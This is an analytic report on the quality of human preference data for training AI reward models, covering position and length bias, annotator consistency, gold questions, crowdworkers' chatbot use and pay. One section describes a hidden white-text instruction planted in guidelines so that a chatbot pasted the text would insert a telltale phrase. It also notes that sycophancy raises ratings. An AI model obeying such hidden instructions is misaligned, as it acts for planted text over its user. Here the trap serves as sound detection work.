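Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference preferred the second response in 41.6% of comparisons and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether people favoured the response they read last or whether stronger models had supplied more of the second responses. Randomising the order of the responses would have ruled out the latter explanation.

Kirk and colleagues did randomise the positions. The model on the far right came first in 28.6% of rankings, compared with 25% expected by chance, and the models in the other three positions each came first in about 24%. The effect was far larger when GPT-4o replaced the participants and held the conversations itself. It ranked the first model top 44.9% of the time and the last model top only 7.2% of the time. A laboratory that mixes human and machine labels therefore needs to randomise the order for both.

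Length had a bigger effect on people's choices than position did. In the opening round of *PRISM-X*, each additional 100 characters in a response was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant would choose it. At that rate, if one of two otherwise equal responses were 100 characters longer, participants would pick it about 61% of the time. Longer answers may be more useful, however, and the study did not vary length independently of content. Bansal and colleagues found no noticeable difference in length between preferred and rejected responses, but the responses in their study had a fairly low length limit.

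Capping response length during data collection doesn't necessarily prevent trained models from writing longer responses. The chatbots in the original PRISM dataset were told to stay under 50 words, but the two models that Kirk and colleagues trained on that dataset still wrote opening responses of about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the model they started from.

The evidence on confident answers is weaker. Kirk and colleagues had another AI model score how far each response committed to a position instead of hedging. Commitment made no difference to people's ratings, but it raised the odds of a first-place ranking by only 7% per point on a ten-point scale. Flattery and excessive agreement had a clearer effect of 2.25 rating points out of 100 for each point of sycophancy, after adjusting for length. These results don't measure how people respond to a confident factual error. Lambert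 also lists formatting and prefix bias, the tendency to judge a response largely by its opening, as known biases.

### Whether the same person would choose again

The most direct test of stability is to show someone the same comparison twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response in 51 (68%), including 34 of the 46 they had first labelled "much better" and 17 of the 29 they had labelled "slightly better". The team then trained and tested its model only on the strong preferences. With so few repeats, the difference in consistency between strong and slight preferences could easily be due to chance.

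A figure such as 68% has more than one interpretation. If a person picks A with probability p on each occasion, independently of the last, the chance of two matching answers is:

P(same answer) = p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 68% when p is 0.8, so the participants may have leaned fairly clearly one way on every comparison. But the rate would be the same if they had firm views on 36% of the comparisons and chose at random on the other 64%. Repeating each comparison only once can't distinguish these cases, even though every label carries some information in the first and most carry none in the second.

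### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues build their argument on this problem. Since the 1960s, survey researchers have known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, often to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In one classic study, the same people's answers to some political questions, given at different times, were only weakly related. Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four types:

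- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference to report. It should be excluded or count for less.
- A constructed preference is one that the annotator puts together on the spot from whatever stands out. One person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.
- A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the process, such as a confusing task. One annotator gave 47 and then 1 to a response that merely repeated the prompt.
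- A genuine preference reflects the annotator's values or tastes, though it may not be fully settled.

Each kind of instability has a proposed test. Repeating an item after a delay reveals non-attitudes, and rewording it without changing its meaning reveals constructed preferences. Swapping the order of the responses identifies annotators who answer with little thought. A fourth test checks whether an annotator's answers to different items about the same value form a coherent position.

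None of the four tests detects an annotator who consistently applies their own definition of "helpful" or always picks the longer answer. Finding such annotators requires interviews or statistical comparisons between groups of annotators. The tests also can't create a preference where an annotator has none, so a laboratory can only exclude a non-attitude or give it less weight.

### What the inconsistency figures count

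Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people from many countries rated chatbot responses from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 annotators each rated how harmful 150 prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues used software to pick out pairs of similar texts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

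Both numbers include differences that may be reasonable. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical prompts and responses. In the rest, people may have been rating better and worse answers to much the same question. A robustness check with the same similarity threshold but a much wider pool found that 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%) were inconsistent, so the rate evidently depends a lot on which pairs are included.

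The PluriHarms pairs came from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of these, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other. The figure of 240 includes about 106 cases in which annotators agreed and rated that prompt more than 15 points higher, which the more detailed analysis accepts as consistent. The stricter count is 78 of 673, or 11.6%. It includes gaps of more than 30 points between prompts with the same meaning, and gaps of more than 15 points that went against the researchers' judgment. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

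In the best-known example, a PRISM participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, since no plausible preference would produce such scores. But the scores may also have varied because PRISM participants rated up to four responses together at the start of a conversation, and the same greeting could look better beside a broken reply than beside a warmer one.

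They classified only the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, response and model were all identical. They called 25 of them non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artefacts and 1 a genuine but unsettled preference. Because they had selected cases with large differences, these shares don't describe annotations in general. The classification also relied on the researchers' own view of whether anyone could have a preference about the content, which helps explain why they classified all 18 exchanges of greetings and thanks as non-attitudes.

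The published figure of 18.6% for reversed harm verdicts appears to be the sum of two results. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote. Keeping only the more consistent half of the annotators reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and keeping only the less consistent half reversed it on 11. Filtering out inconsistent annotators therefore probably reversed 11.3% of the verdicts.

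This analysis also uses "inconsistent" differently, to mean that a person's scores vary widely across different prompts on one theme, relative to that person's usual spread. But the PluriHarms prompts were written to range from harmless to clearly harmful. An annotator who separates mild prompts from severe ones may therefore look inconsistent, while one who gives every prompt on a theme a high score looks reliable. This could partly explain why the "consistent" annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average.

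Both datasets use rating scales, so neither shows how often people reverse a choice between two responses. The researchers did not train a model on filtered data, and they call the effect on reward models an open question. Their evidence justifies testing for stability, but it is not enough to predict the results for a preference dataset.

### Does the noise average out?

Unstable answers might not matter in a large dataset, because random errors cancel. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot responses, offers some support for this. It repeatedly split its labels into random halves and estimated people's preferences from each half. The two sets of estimates agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of about 0.97.

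Ghafouri and colleagues answer that some inconsistency is systematic and therefore survives averaging. Their evidence is the link between inconsistency and lower harm ratings, which may partly be a product of the measure. Position and length are better examples. Random placement turns a preference for the right-hand side into noise that averages out, but it does not remove a preference for longer responses. Both halves of a dataset would reproduce that preference, so the reliability would still be high.

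They answer the objection that repeats cost too much by arguing that repeating a small subset is enough to be useful. They suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, each at least 20 items after its first showing and preferably in another session. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a $5,000 project. They don't say how little testing would be enough for a laboratory.

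### What 1,000 repeats can show

In a dataset of 50,000 comparisons, each labeled once by one of 200 annotators, repeating a random 2% adds 1,000 labels. At $1 per label, this raises the cost from $50,000 to $51,000.

Suppose annotators give the same answer in 800 of the 1,000 repeats. The true rate for the dataset is probably between about 77.5% and 82.5%, or in a somewhat wider range if a few annotators are much less stable than the rest. This is precise enough to compare two vendors or to notice that a new version of the guidelines has made answers less stable. Results for smaller groups are less precise. With ten topics and 100 repeats each, every topic's rate has a margin of about eight points.

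With only five repeats per annotator, a vendor can learn very little about any individual. If all 200 annotators were equally stable and matched their earlier answers 80% of the time, about 12 would still match on two or fewer repeats by chance. A vendor that dismissed those 12 would be penalizing them for bad luck. Ghafouri and colleagues advise 15 to 20 repeats per person for assessing individuals, which would bring the total here to 3,000 to 4,000, or 6% to 8% of the dataset.

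The design of the repeats matters too. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators judged how similar two responses were and saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the order reversed. A changed answer could therefore be due to either the delay or the new order. Showing 500 of the 1,000 repeats in the original order and 500 in reverse would separate the two effects, but only if they differ by roughly five percentage points or more. The main dataset is better for measuring an overall lean to one side, since 50,000 labels are enough to measure it to within half a percentage point if the order was random.

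No number of repeats would show that the chosen answers were correct, or that other people would have chosen them.

### Clauses on format and stability

The evidence supports four requirements:

- The organisation shall keep a copy of the question as annotators saw it, with every answer option, the sequence of questions and any time limit, and shall link each label to the version in use.
- The platform shall place responses in random order and record their positions with each label.
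- Annotators shall judge a random 2% of comparisons again, and at least 300, without seeing their earlier answers.
- The organisation shall report how often the two answers matched, with the number of repeats, the delay between them and the way it counted ties.

An auditor can check that the stored copy of a task matches what annotators see by comparing it with a live task. To check that the order of responses was random, the auditor can count how often each model's responses appeared on the left. If the newer of two models appeared on the left in 52% of 50,000 comparisons, the order was almost certainly not random.

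The third clause sets a minimum of 300 repeats because 2% of a small dataset would be too few. Precision depends mainly on the number of repeats and hardly at all on their share of the dataset. In a dataset of 5,000 comparisons, 2% would give only 100 repeats and a margin of error of about eight points, while 300 repeats give a margin of about 4.5 points. The 2% share and the minimum of 300 are both judgements about cost, and a committee could reasonably choose other numbers.

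The standard should not set a minimum for the self-consistency rate. Annotators could reach 100% by always choosing the longer response, and a vendor could raise its rate by supplying easy comparisons. Careful annotators may also have a low rate when the two responses are nearly the same. The laboratory or the platform should choose which comparisons to repeat after the first labels have arrived, so that the vendor can't know them in advance. The dataset should keep both answers but mark the second as a repeat. Otherwise a team might train on the same person's judgement twice.

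## How annotators are qualified and checked

A vendor that promises qualified annotators may mean any of four things, and each is different evidence about the labels.

- Credentials are what annotators bring with them, such as a degree, a work history or fluency in a language. They suggest that someone knows a subject, but not that they can apply a laboratory's guidelines.
- An entry test has applicants do a sample of the work before they join. Its value depends on how closely the sample resembles the real comparisons and on who wrote the expected answers.
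- Training teaches the guidelines and the platform. It can change what annotators prefer as well as how carefully they work.
- Checks during the work reveal whether people who passed a test in the first week still read both answers in the sixth.

If a standard only required "qualified" annotators, a vendor could choose whichever form of qualification was cheapest. China's standard requires training and an examination, but an organiser could comply without asking for any credentials.

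### What three projects asked of annotators

OpenAI screened applicants for InstructGPT on four criteria:

1. Agreement with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings.
2. Agreement with the researchers' rankings of several responses to the same prompt.
3. The quality of the answers they wrote to a few sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
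4. Their own account of the topics and cultural groups for which they could recognise sensitive speech.

The researchers set "soft cutoffs" of 75% agreement on sensitive texts and on rankings, and a score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. Applicants' own accounts have no correct answer, so the team made the final choice subjectively, using anonymised data.

An auditor could recompute the three scores but couldn't tell why OpenAI accepted one applicant with 73% and rejected another with 78%. Such scores are also imprecise. On a test of 40 comparisons, someone who agrees with the researchers 75% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 62% to 88%. Selecting for agreement with researchers does fit a project meant mainly to express the researchers' judgement.

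NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference relied more on credentials. Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for science and mathematics tasks, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for tasks in other languages, but set no such condition for general tasks. An auditor can check a degree or an employment record more easily than whether the credential improved the labels. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.896 for general tasks, 0.894 for science and 0.897 for code. These figures don't show whether credentials helped, because the team had already removed outlying labels and the tasks differed in difficulty. A laboratory could test this by giving the same science comparisons to annotators with and without degrees.

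For an earlier dataset, HelpSteer, NVIDIA had annotators take a course and complete preliminary assignments, and only those who passed joined the project.

Anthropic's early project did much less screening. Bai and colleagues invited US workers with "master" status on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They reviewed the most prolific workers' conversations, kept the workers who wrote varied and sophisticated messages, and banned a few whose data was very poor. They checked writing instead of agreement because it was easier to check and because they guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well.

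The workers' 63% agreement with researchers doesn't settle whether this guess was right, because the workers' role was unclear. A clearer sign of careless judging is that they often preferred responses with web addresses that didn't work, although the team had told them that "lying isn't helpful". A dead link is unhelpful by almost any definition, and workers could have found it by clicking. A few test questions with dead links would have shown which workers checked links.

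### Gold questions and attention checks

An attention check is an instruction to choose a particular answer, such as "Please select Response 1", and it detects annotators who aren't reading. A gold question looks like any other comparison, so it also tests judgement. Speech researchers, who call attention checks "trapping questions", have studied both kinds of check for longer than chatbot developers.

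In *Effect of Trapping Questions on the Reliability of Speech Quality Judgments* (2015), Naderi, Polzehl and colleagues had 179 workers rate 200 German recordings that a laboratory panel had already rated. The platform assigned each worker to one of four groups. One group had no trapping questions. In another, a voice interrupted a recording, explained that the team wanted people to work conscientiously, and asked the listener to select a particular answer. The other two groups heard animal noises in some recordings. One of these groups had to name the animal straight away, which took little effort, while the other had to name all the animals at the end of the job, so anyone who hadn't been listening would have to play everything again.

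| Trapping question | Submissions rejected | Correlation with laboratory ratings | Typical gap from laboratory ratings (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.886 | 0.426 |
| Message about the value of the work | 2 | 0.909 | 0.375 |
| Name the animal at once | 1 | 0.897 | 0.411 |
| Name all the animals at the end | 46 | 0.909 | 0.390 |

The message did best overall, although it led to only two rejections. Removing two submissions could hardly have changed the averages, so if the effect is real, it must have come from workers taking more care. The hardest check removed 46 submissions and did no better. A standard that judged checks by how many submissions they removed would wrongly favour the hardest check over the message.

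However, the differences are small. Ratings from the group with the message were statistically compatible with the laboratory's for 35 of 50 kinds of sound fault, compared with 27 for the group without a check. Naderi and colleagues report this difference as significant (p = 0.023), but their calculation appears to ignore chance variation in the 27. An ordinary comparison of the two counts gives a p-value of about 0.10. The workers were mainly students in Germany, many of whom had taken part in laboratory studies, and they may have been more receptive to an appeal than most crowdworkers.

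Naderi and Cutler used the five repeat runs of their speech-rating test to study gold questions. They split the submissions by whether the worker had answered the gold question correctly. The tested systems' average scores correlated between runs at 0.995 for submissions that passed and 0.824 for those that failed. Part of this gap may be because fewer submissions failed, and averages of fewer ratings vary more. Naderi and Cutler warn that the unequal group sizes prevent an exact estimate.

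Only eight submissions across all five runs failed the trapping question, probably because the training included a sample. Naderi and Cutler would still keep it, since earlier research suggests that its presence alone makes people more careful.

### Gold questions for preference data

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to chatbot comparisons, reported in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. They recruited 90 people through Prolific, a platform for research participants, and asked them to pick the safer of two responses. Each person judged nine pairs, including two test questions, and received a bonus worth half the base payment for answering both test questions correctly. For 45 people, the test questions were real gold questions. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response.

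The researchers then measured how often people matched the existing labels on the seven ordinary pairs.

| Test questions | Passed both | Failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Gold questions separated the two groups of annotators better, but only by about four points, in a small sample where each person answered seven ordinary questions. The attention checks were also flawed because the researchers added the instruction to the user's prompt, where a careful reader might have taken it for part of the conversation. In one pair, the instruction was to select a response that explained how to make a former partner feel bad on social media, although the task was to choose the safer response. Some annotators who failed the checks may therefore have been following the task instructions.

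Liu, Cai and colleagues derive two criteria for gold questions. The answer should be highly certain, because otherwise nobody can tell a thoughtful disagreement from a guess. Their example of an unsuitable question is a choice between two long, similar answers to "What is the history of the bed?", where neither is clearly better. The question should also look like the rest of the work, because annotators who can spot it will save their effort for it. The researchers recommend a few dozen to about a hundred gold questions, since annotators can learn to recognise a small set.

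Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest finding gold questions cheaply by choosing the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident. On most of six preference datasets, one such model matched more than 90% of the recorded choices in the tenth of pairs where it was most confident. But a model can be confident and wrong, and this method would then mark the wrong answer as correct. Anthropic's preference model, for instance, strongly favoured a fluent but wrong explanation of the US electoral system over an honest "I don't know". If an organiser used that pair as a gold question and accepted the model's choice as correct, annotators who checked the facts would fail. Anthropic's researchers had written the wrong answer, so the model may make such mistakes less often on real responses. Liu, Cai and colleagues also suggest that experts review the model's selection, and a standard should require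 this.

### Why more questions help less than expected

A test's reliability rises quickly with its length if annotators' level of care stays the same. But annotators who earn a bonus for passing can adjust how hard they work. If the test is long enough that good work almost always passes, someone comfortably above the pass mark can take a little less care and still pass.

Liu, Cai and colleagues work this out with a standard economic model of an employer who can't observe a worker's effort. If q is the chance that an annotator passes, then q(1 − q) is the variance of the result, which measures how much luck remains in it. When the employer sets the bonus and the pass mark so that annotators choose the desired level of effort, the lowest variance the employer can guarantee shrinks with the number of gold questions n at this rate:

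variance of the result ∝ 1 / √(n ln n)

Going from 10 to 100 gold questions therefore reduces the variance by a factor of about 4.5. If annotators didn't adjust their effort, the variance would fall exponentially. The result depends on assumptions about how people weigh money against effort, but it is a reason not to let a single test decide someone's pay or job.

### A test with ten gold questions

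Suppose a vendor uses ten gold questions and a pass mark of eight. If an annotator matches the key with probability p on each question, independently of the others, the chance of passing is:

P(pass) = 45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

The three terms cover exactly eight, nine and ten matches. The table gives the results for three annotators on this test and on a 50-question test with a pass mark of 40, also 80%.

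| Annotator | Matches the key | Passes with 8 of 10 | Passes with 40 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, and nearly always agrees with the key | 90% | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Guesses | 50% | 0.05 | Almost 0 |
| Careful, but sincerely disagrees with 30% of the key | 70% | 0.38 | 0.08 |

The short test rejects 95% of guessers, as the vendor intends, but it also rejects most of the careful annotators who disagree with the answer key. The longer test is fairer to annotators who agree with the key, but its extra questions cause it to reject even more of those who disagree.

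The test can therefore change which views end up in the data. If 30 of 100 applicants disagree with the key in this way and the other 70 agree with it, about 11 of the 30 and 65 of the 70 pass the short test. Dissenters make up 30% of applicants but only about 15% of those who pass, or about 3% with the longer test. The dataset would then show high agreement, and nobody could tell from the labels that this agreement came from how the vendor selected annotators.

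Repeated tests can also remove good annotators. An annotator who passes each round with probability 0.93 has only a 48% chance of passing ten rounds in a row. If a single failure meant removal, the vendor would lose about half of such annotators by chance over ten rounds.

### Clear errors and contested values

These problems mostly disappear if the gold questions are about clear errors, such as a dead link, a wrong sum or an answer in the wrong language. People who disagree about politics or manners will still answer these questions the same way, so a wrong answer is good evidence of carelessness.

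A gold question about contested values needs a justification, and the kind of justification depends on the annotators' declared role. If they are applying the company's policy, the organiser can point to the rule that produces the expected answer. An annotator who disagrees with the rule can still apply it, and one who can't or won't is unsuitable for that job. If the labels are meant to show what a community thinks, no such rule exists. In the earlier example of a joke about religion, the 40 people whose reactions the company wanted to record would fail a gold question with the answer "not offensive".

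An organiser could test a doubtful gold question by showing it to 20 or 30 people who haven't seen the answer key. If a quarter of them choose the other response and can explain why, the question measures opinion. The trial must exclude anyone who has passed an earlier test based on the same key, because their agreement would prove very little.

### Whether the judgement is human

Gold questions, which have clear correct answers, give little protection against annotators who hand the work to a chatbot, because these are the questions a chatbot is most likely to get right. An annotator who did this could pass every check, agree with colleagues who used the same chatbot, and answer repeated items consistently, leaving the laboratory paying human rates for AI feedback.

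The best recent measurements of chatbot use come from surveys. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave 250 people in the United States a short questionnaire about drones in July and August 2025, and recorded keystrokes, pasted text and switches between browser tabs. They suspected chatbot use in under 10% of cases on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. These figures include people who may only have had a chatbot polish their own answer. The researchers didn't know for certain who had used one, and only about 50 people took the basic version of the survey on each platform, but sampling error can't explain a gap that large.

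All the participants had platform approval rates above 98%, and many organisers treat a high approval rate as a qualification. On Mechanical Turk, it evidently didn't keep chatbot users out.

Earlier estimates fall in between. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers relied on language models to produce text, and a 2025 survey in which 34% of Prolific participants reported using them for open-ended questions. The 34% figure needn't conflict with Xu and Malkin's much lower one for Prolific, which is based on signs of use in one survey rather than on self-reports.

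These figures all concern written answers, and none is a rate for preference labels. A preference label is a click, so it leaves no pasted text behind. Annotators may have less reason to ask a chatbot because clicking takes less effort than writing, but comparing two long technical answers is hard, so the temptation could be just as strong. A short written reason for each choice, as in HelpSteer3-Preference, gives an auditor something to examine, although Xu and Malkin note that detection software is unreliable even on longer texts.

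Measures to prevent AI use had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, they found no sign of it, though it had already been rare on Prolific. When they disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, the quality of the answers fell. They recommend recording keystrokes, which they did with participants' consent. For annotators who work full days, that would be quite intrusive surveillance, and a standard should at least require organisers to tell them about it.

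### Hidden text in the guidelines

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had 25 machine-learning experts compare research plans written by two AI models, with 45 minutes allotted for each comparison. After catching one annotator using a language model during a pilot, they added warnings to the guidelines and set a trap. An instruction in white text on the white page said to include the phrase "light-weight to create" word for word in the justification. A person reading the page wouldn't see the instruction, but a chatbot would receive it if someone pasted in the whole document, and might follow it.

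The hidden-text trap is easy to set, and a strange phrase in a justification is much stronger evidence than a positive result from detection software. But it catches only people who paste the whole text, and a screenshot would avoid it. It could also catch innocent people, since screen-reading software may read the hidden line aloud to a blind annotator, who would reasonably follow it. The line also becomes visible if someone copies the guidelines into a plain text editor. An organiser who finds the phrase should ask the annotator about it before removing them. Hidden text is also an instruction, so it belongs in the archive of guidelines that an auditor sees.

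### AI assistance in the open

Some organisers let annotators use AI assistants, which others try to prevent. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how annotators at the company Skywork AI checked preference labels using search engines and AI assistants. Before a person saw a comparison, a language model wrote notes on it, including the type of task, how controversial it was and specific guidelines for judging it. Annotators had to check facts with a search engine and have an AI model run any code. They could not leave the labelling entirely to AI, and they remained responsible for the final judgement.

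The team tested how much this help mattered by having the same annotators work on three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions. They then trained a reward model on each annotated set and averaged its scores on several benchmarks.

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before this annotation | 71.0 | – |
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
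| The AI-written notes as well | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full procedure, with search and AI tools | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Before the experiment, models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the notes alone may have made no real difference. The gain from the full procedure is much too large to be explained by those initial differences, but the procedure combined search engines, AI tools and stricter instructions, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. In a related test, using 2025 language models to filter the data without people raised the score by only 0.1. Newer models may well do better.

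The benchmarks may also overstate the quality of AI-assisted labels. One of them is RewardBench, and Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 determined some of its reference answers. People who consult AI may match those answers more often without judging any better.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues use the term "human annotation" for labels made with help from language models. HelpSteer3-Preference is also human-annotated, but its annotators were not allowed to use language models. A buyer who sees only that description can't tell the two apart. Assisted labels seem useful for checking facts and code. But when labels are supposed to show what people think, AI-written guidelines on each item could easily influence the answer.

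### Six requirements for qualification and checking

The standard could require the organisation to:

1. publish the pass mark for each test and check, and the number of attempts allowed;
2. report how many applicants passed, how many annotators it later removed, and why;
3. record who wrote each gold answer and on what grounds, with the relevant guideline for any answer that involves contested values;
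4. give removed annotators a reason and let them appeal to someone who didn't make the decision;
5. review the gold answers before it retests annotators on changed guidelines;
6. state which AI tools annotators may use, and record with each label what kind of help they had.

The standard shouldn't set the pass mark, because the right one depends on the questions. A published pass mark lets annotators aim for the minimum, but they can usually work it out from experience, and the gold questions stay secret. An auditor can recompute a sample of test results from the platform's logs and look for people who worked despite failing or were excluded despite passing. OpenAI's soft cutoffs would satisfy the first requirement only if the company also recorded its reasons for each exception.

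Pass and removal rates need interpretation. A test that 99% of applicants pass screens out almost nobody, while a high failure rate on political questions may mean the vendor is selecting annotators for their opinions. The second requirement should therefore cover each type of task separately.

Appeals protect the data as well as the annotators, because they can expose errors in the answer key. If many annotators who do well on other gold questions get one wrong, the organiser should check the key before blaming them. Wang and colleagues report that Translated, one of the vendors for HelpSteer3-Preference, has a documented process for appealing bad ratings and disciplinary decisions. An auditor could ask how many appeals succeeded and whether the organiser then corrected the key for everyone else.

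Retesting annotators without reviewing the answer key can penalize those who follow the current guidelines. Suppose a company starts prioritizing truthfulness over helpfulness, as OpenAI did for its final evaluations of InstructGPT, and this reverses three of ten gold answers. If nobody updates the key, an annotator who follows the new guidelines perfectly scores seven and fails, while one who ignores the change scores ten.

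The rule on AI assistance is the hardest to check, because annotators can use a chatbot on their phones and leave no trace. A record with three values would be enough for most purposes: no AI help, AI used to check facts or code, and AI advice on which response was better. An auditor could confirm that the record exists, that annotators received the rules, and that the organiser looked for undeclared use and reported the results. Annotators will declare AI use only if they can do so without losing pay, so the penalty should be for concealing it.

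## Pay and working conditions

The posted rate is the hourly pay advertised for annotation work, such as $15. The vendor may actually pay a piece rate, a fixed sum per comparison, which matches the posted rate only if each comparison takes as long as the vendor assumes. Effective hourly pay is what an annotator receives divided by all the time they spend, including training, waiting and rejected work.

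### From $15 an hour to $10.13

Suppose an annotator judges 40 comparisons at $0.75 each and spends three minutes on each one. The annotator earns $30 in two hours, or $15 an hour. If training and reading the guidelines take another 40 unpaid minutes, the $30 covers two hours and 40 minutes of work, and the rate falls to $11.25 an hour. If the vendor also rejects four comparisons and doesn't pay for them, the annotator receives $27, or about $10.13 an hour.

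Most of the loss comes from the unpaid 40 minutes, which lower the hourly rate less the longer someone stays. Over 400 comparisons, with the same training and the same share of rejections, the rate would be about $13.06 an hour. Annotators whose project ends after a day therefore earn the least per hour. If the first 40 comparisons took four minutes each instead of the three the vendor estimated, effective pay would be $8.10 an hour.

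*A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known measurement of such earnings, though it is now old. It recorded 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage. The average customer paid more than $11 an hour, but the customers who paid least posted far more of the work. The results also depended on whether the researchers counted time spent looking for tasks and time spent on tasks that workers abandoned or customers rejected. A standard that asks for average pay would therefore need to specify which average to report and which time to count, or the figures would not be comparable.

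### What preference work pays

Recent projects mostly report rates rather than measured earnings. The highest come from Community Alignment, a dataset of more than 233,000 comparisons from five countries. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) report that its annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. They don't say how many people were at each end, or whether the training phase was paid. Three annotators for *CommunityBench* (2026) received about $15 an hour, which was above their local minimum wage, to choose between two responses or declare a tie.

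These rates don't indicate what annotation work pays in general. *GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of labelled YouTube comments rather than preferences, lists daily rates of about $4.40 in India, $8.60 in Nigeria and $10.47 to $13.92 in Kenya. If a day means eight hours, the Indian rate is $0.55 an hour. Community Alignment also hired people in India, and its lowest rate anywhere was about 50 times as high. *GENDIS* took its rates from an institutional scale for short-term consultants and published them on the grounds that stating only that annotators were paid was not enough. Publishing rates makes this comparison possible, though it doesn't ensure that the pay is generous.

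Some projects have checked how long their tasks take. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a set of questions for documenting annotated datasets, gives an example in which annotators received $6.25 for 40 tweets. The organisers designed the batch to take no more than 15 minutes, equivalent to $25 an hour, and verified the time during the work. They based the hourly rate on a living-wage calculator and wanted to reduce the pressure to hurry. *QA-Align* (2021), a project on matching information across texts, paid its workers for training and reported that its piece rate of 30 cents came to $12 an hour.

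The price of a label is a poor substitute for these figures because part of it covers the vendor's costs and profit. Lambert estimates that laboratories pay $1 or more per human preference.

### Disputes at Scale AI and Surge AI

Two large vendors have faced lawsuits over the gap between posted and effective pay. In December 2024 a former worker, Steve McKinney, sued Scale AI, which supplied annotators for InstructGPT. According to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), he alleges that Scale recruited people with promises of $25 to $40 an hour and then used algorithms to reduce their payments. He also alleges that Scale wrongly treated its workers as independent contractors, who have no right to California's minimum wage or overtime pay.

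King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million* adds that Scale allegedly took screenshots of workers' computers and cut their pay when a task ran longer than the company's estimate. Scale disputed the claims but agreed to pay $12.5 million without admitting liability, and a San Francisco court gave the settlement preliminary approval. The settlement covers people who did this work while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. King & Siegel is a law firm that represents employees, so its account probably leans towards the workers.

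The US Department of Labor had also been investigating Scale but closed the case in May 2025 (Babu, 2025, *US Department of Labor closes investigation into Scale AI*). Gazetteer SF reported that another former worker, Chloe Agape, sued Scale on the same day over alleged wage theft. Neither the closed investigation nor the settlement established what Scale's annotators had earned per hour.

Later that month Surge AI, whose leaked guidelines became public the same year, faced a similar suit. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) lists claims about the minimum wage, overtime and breaks. Clarkson, the law firm that filed the case, also alleges unpaid training time on its page *AI Taskers and Trainers*. A vendor that logged all required time, not just the minutes spent on accepted tasks, could answer such a claim with figures.

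### Does better pay produce better labels?

A committee on data quality might reasonably ask why pay is its business. The usual argument has four steps:

1. Annotators who earn more take more care.
2. They also stay longer.
3. Careful and experienced annotators give better labels.
4. Pay therefore affects the quality of the data, and a data standard should cover it.

The evidence for step 1 is weak. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, Mason and Watts (2009) varied the pay for small tasks on Mechanical Turk. Higher pay per task led people to complete more tasks, but not more accurately. People who were paid more also thought their work was worth more, so the higher rate apparently didn't seem generous to them. But a quota, where people earned money only for completing a set amount, produced better work for less money than a piece rate.

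*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, 2015) tested bonuses for good work and found that they improved quality on some tasks, such as proofreading, but not on others. It concluded that bonuses help only when a task is "effort-responsive", meaning that trying harder produces a better result. Preference work includes both kinds of task. An annotator who checks every link will find the dead ones, but spending longer comparing two jokes may not show which is funnier. A bonus also requires a correct answer to reward, so it suits identifying clear errors better than judging contested values.

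Step 2 has better support. *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research* (Auer, Behrend and colleagues, 2021) studied 359 Mechanical Turk workers over several sessions. Starting pay and later raises had little influence on performance, but pay predicted who dropped out.

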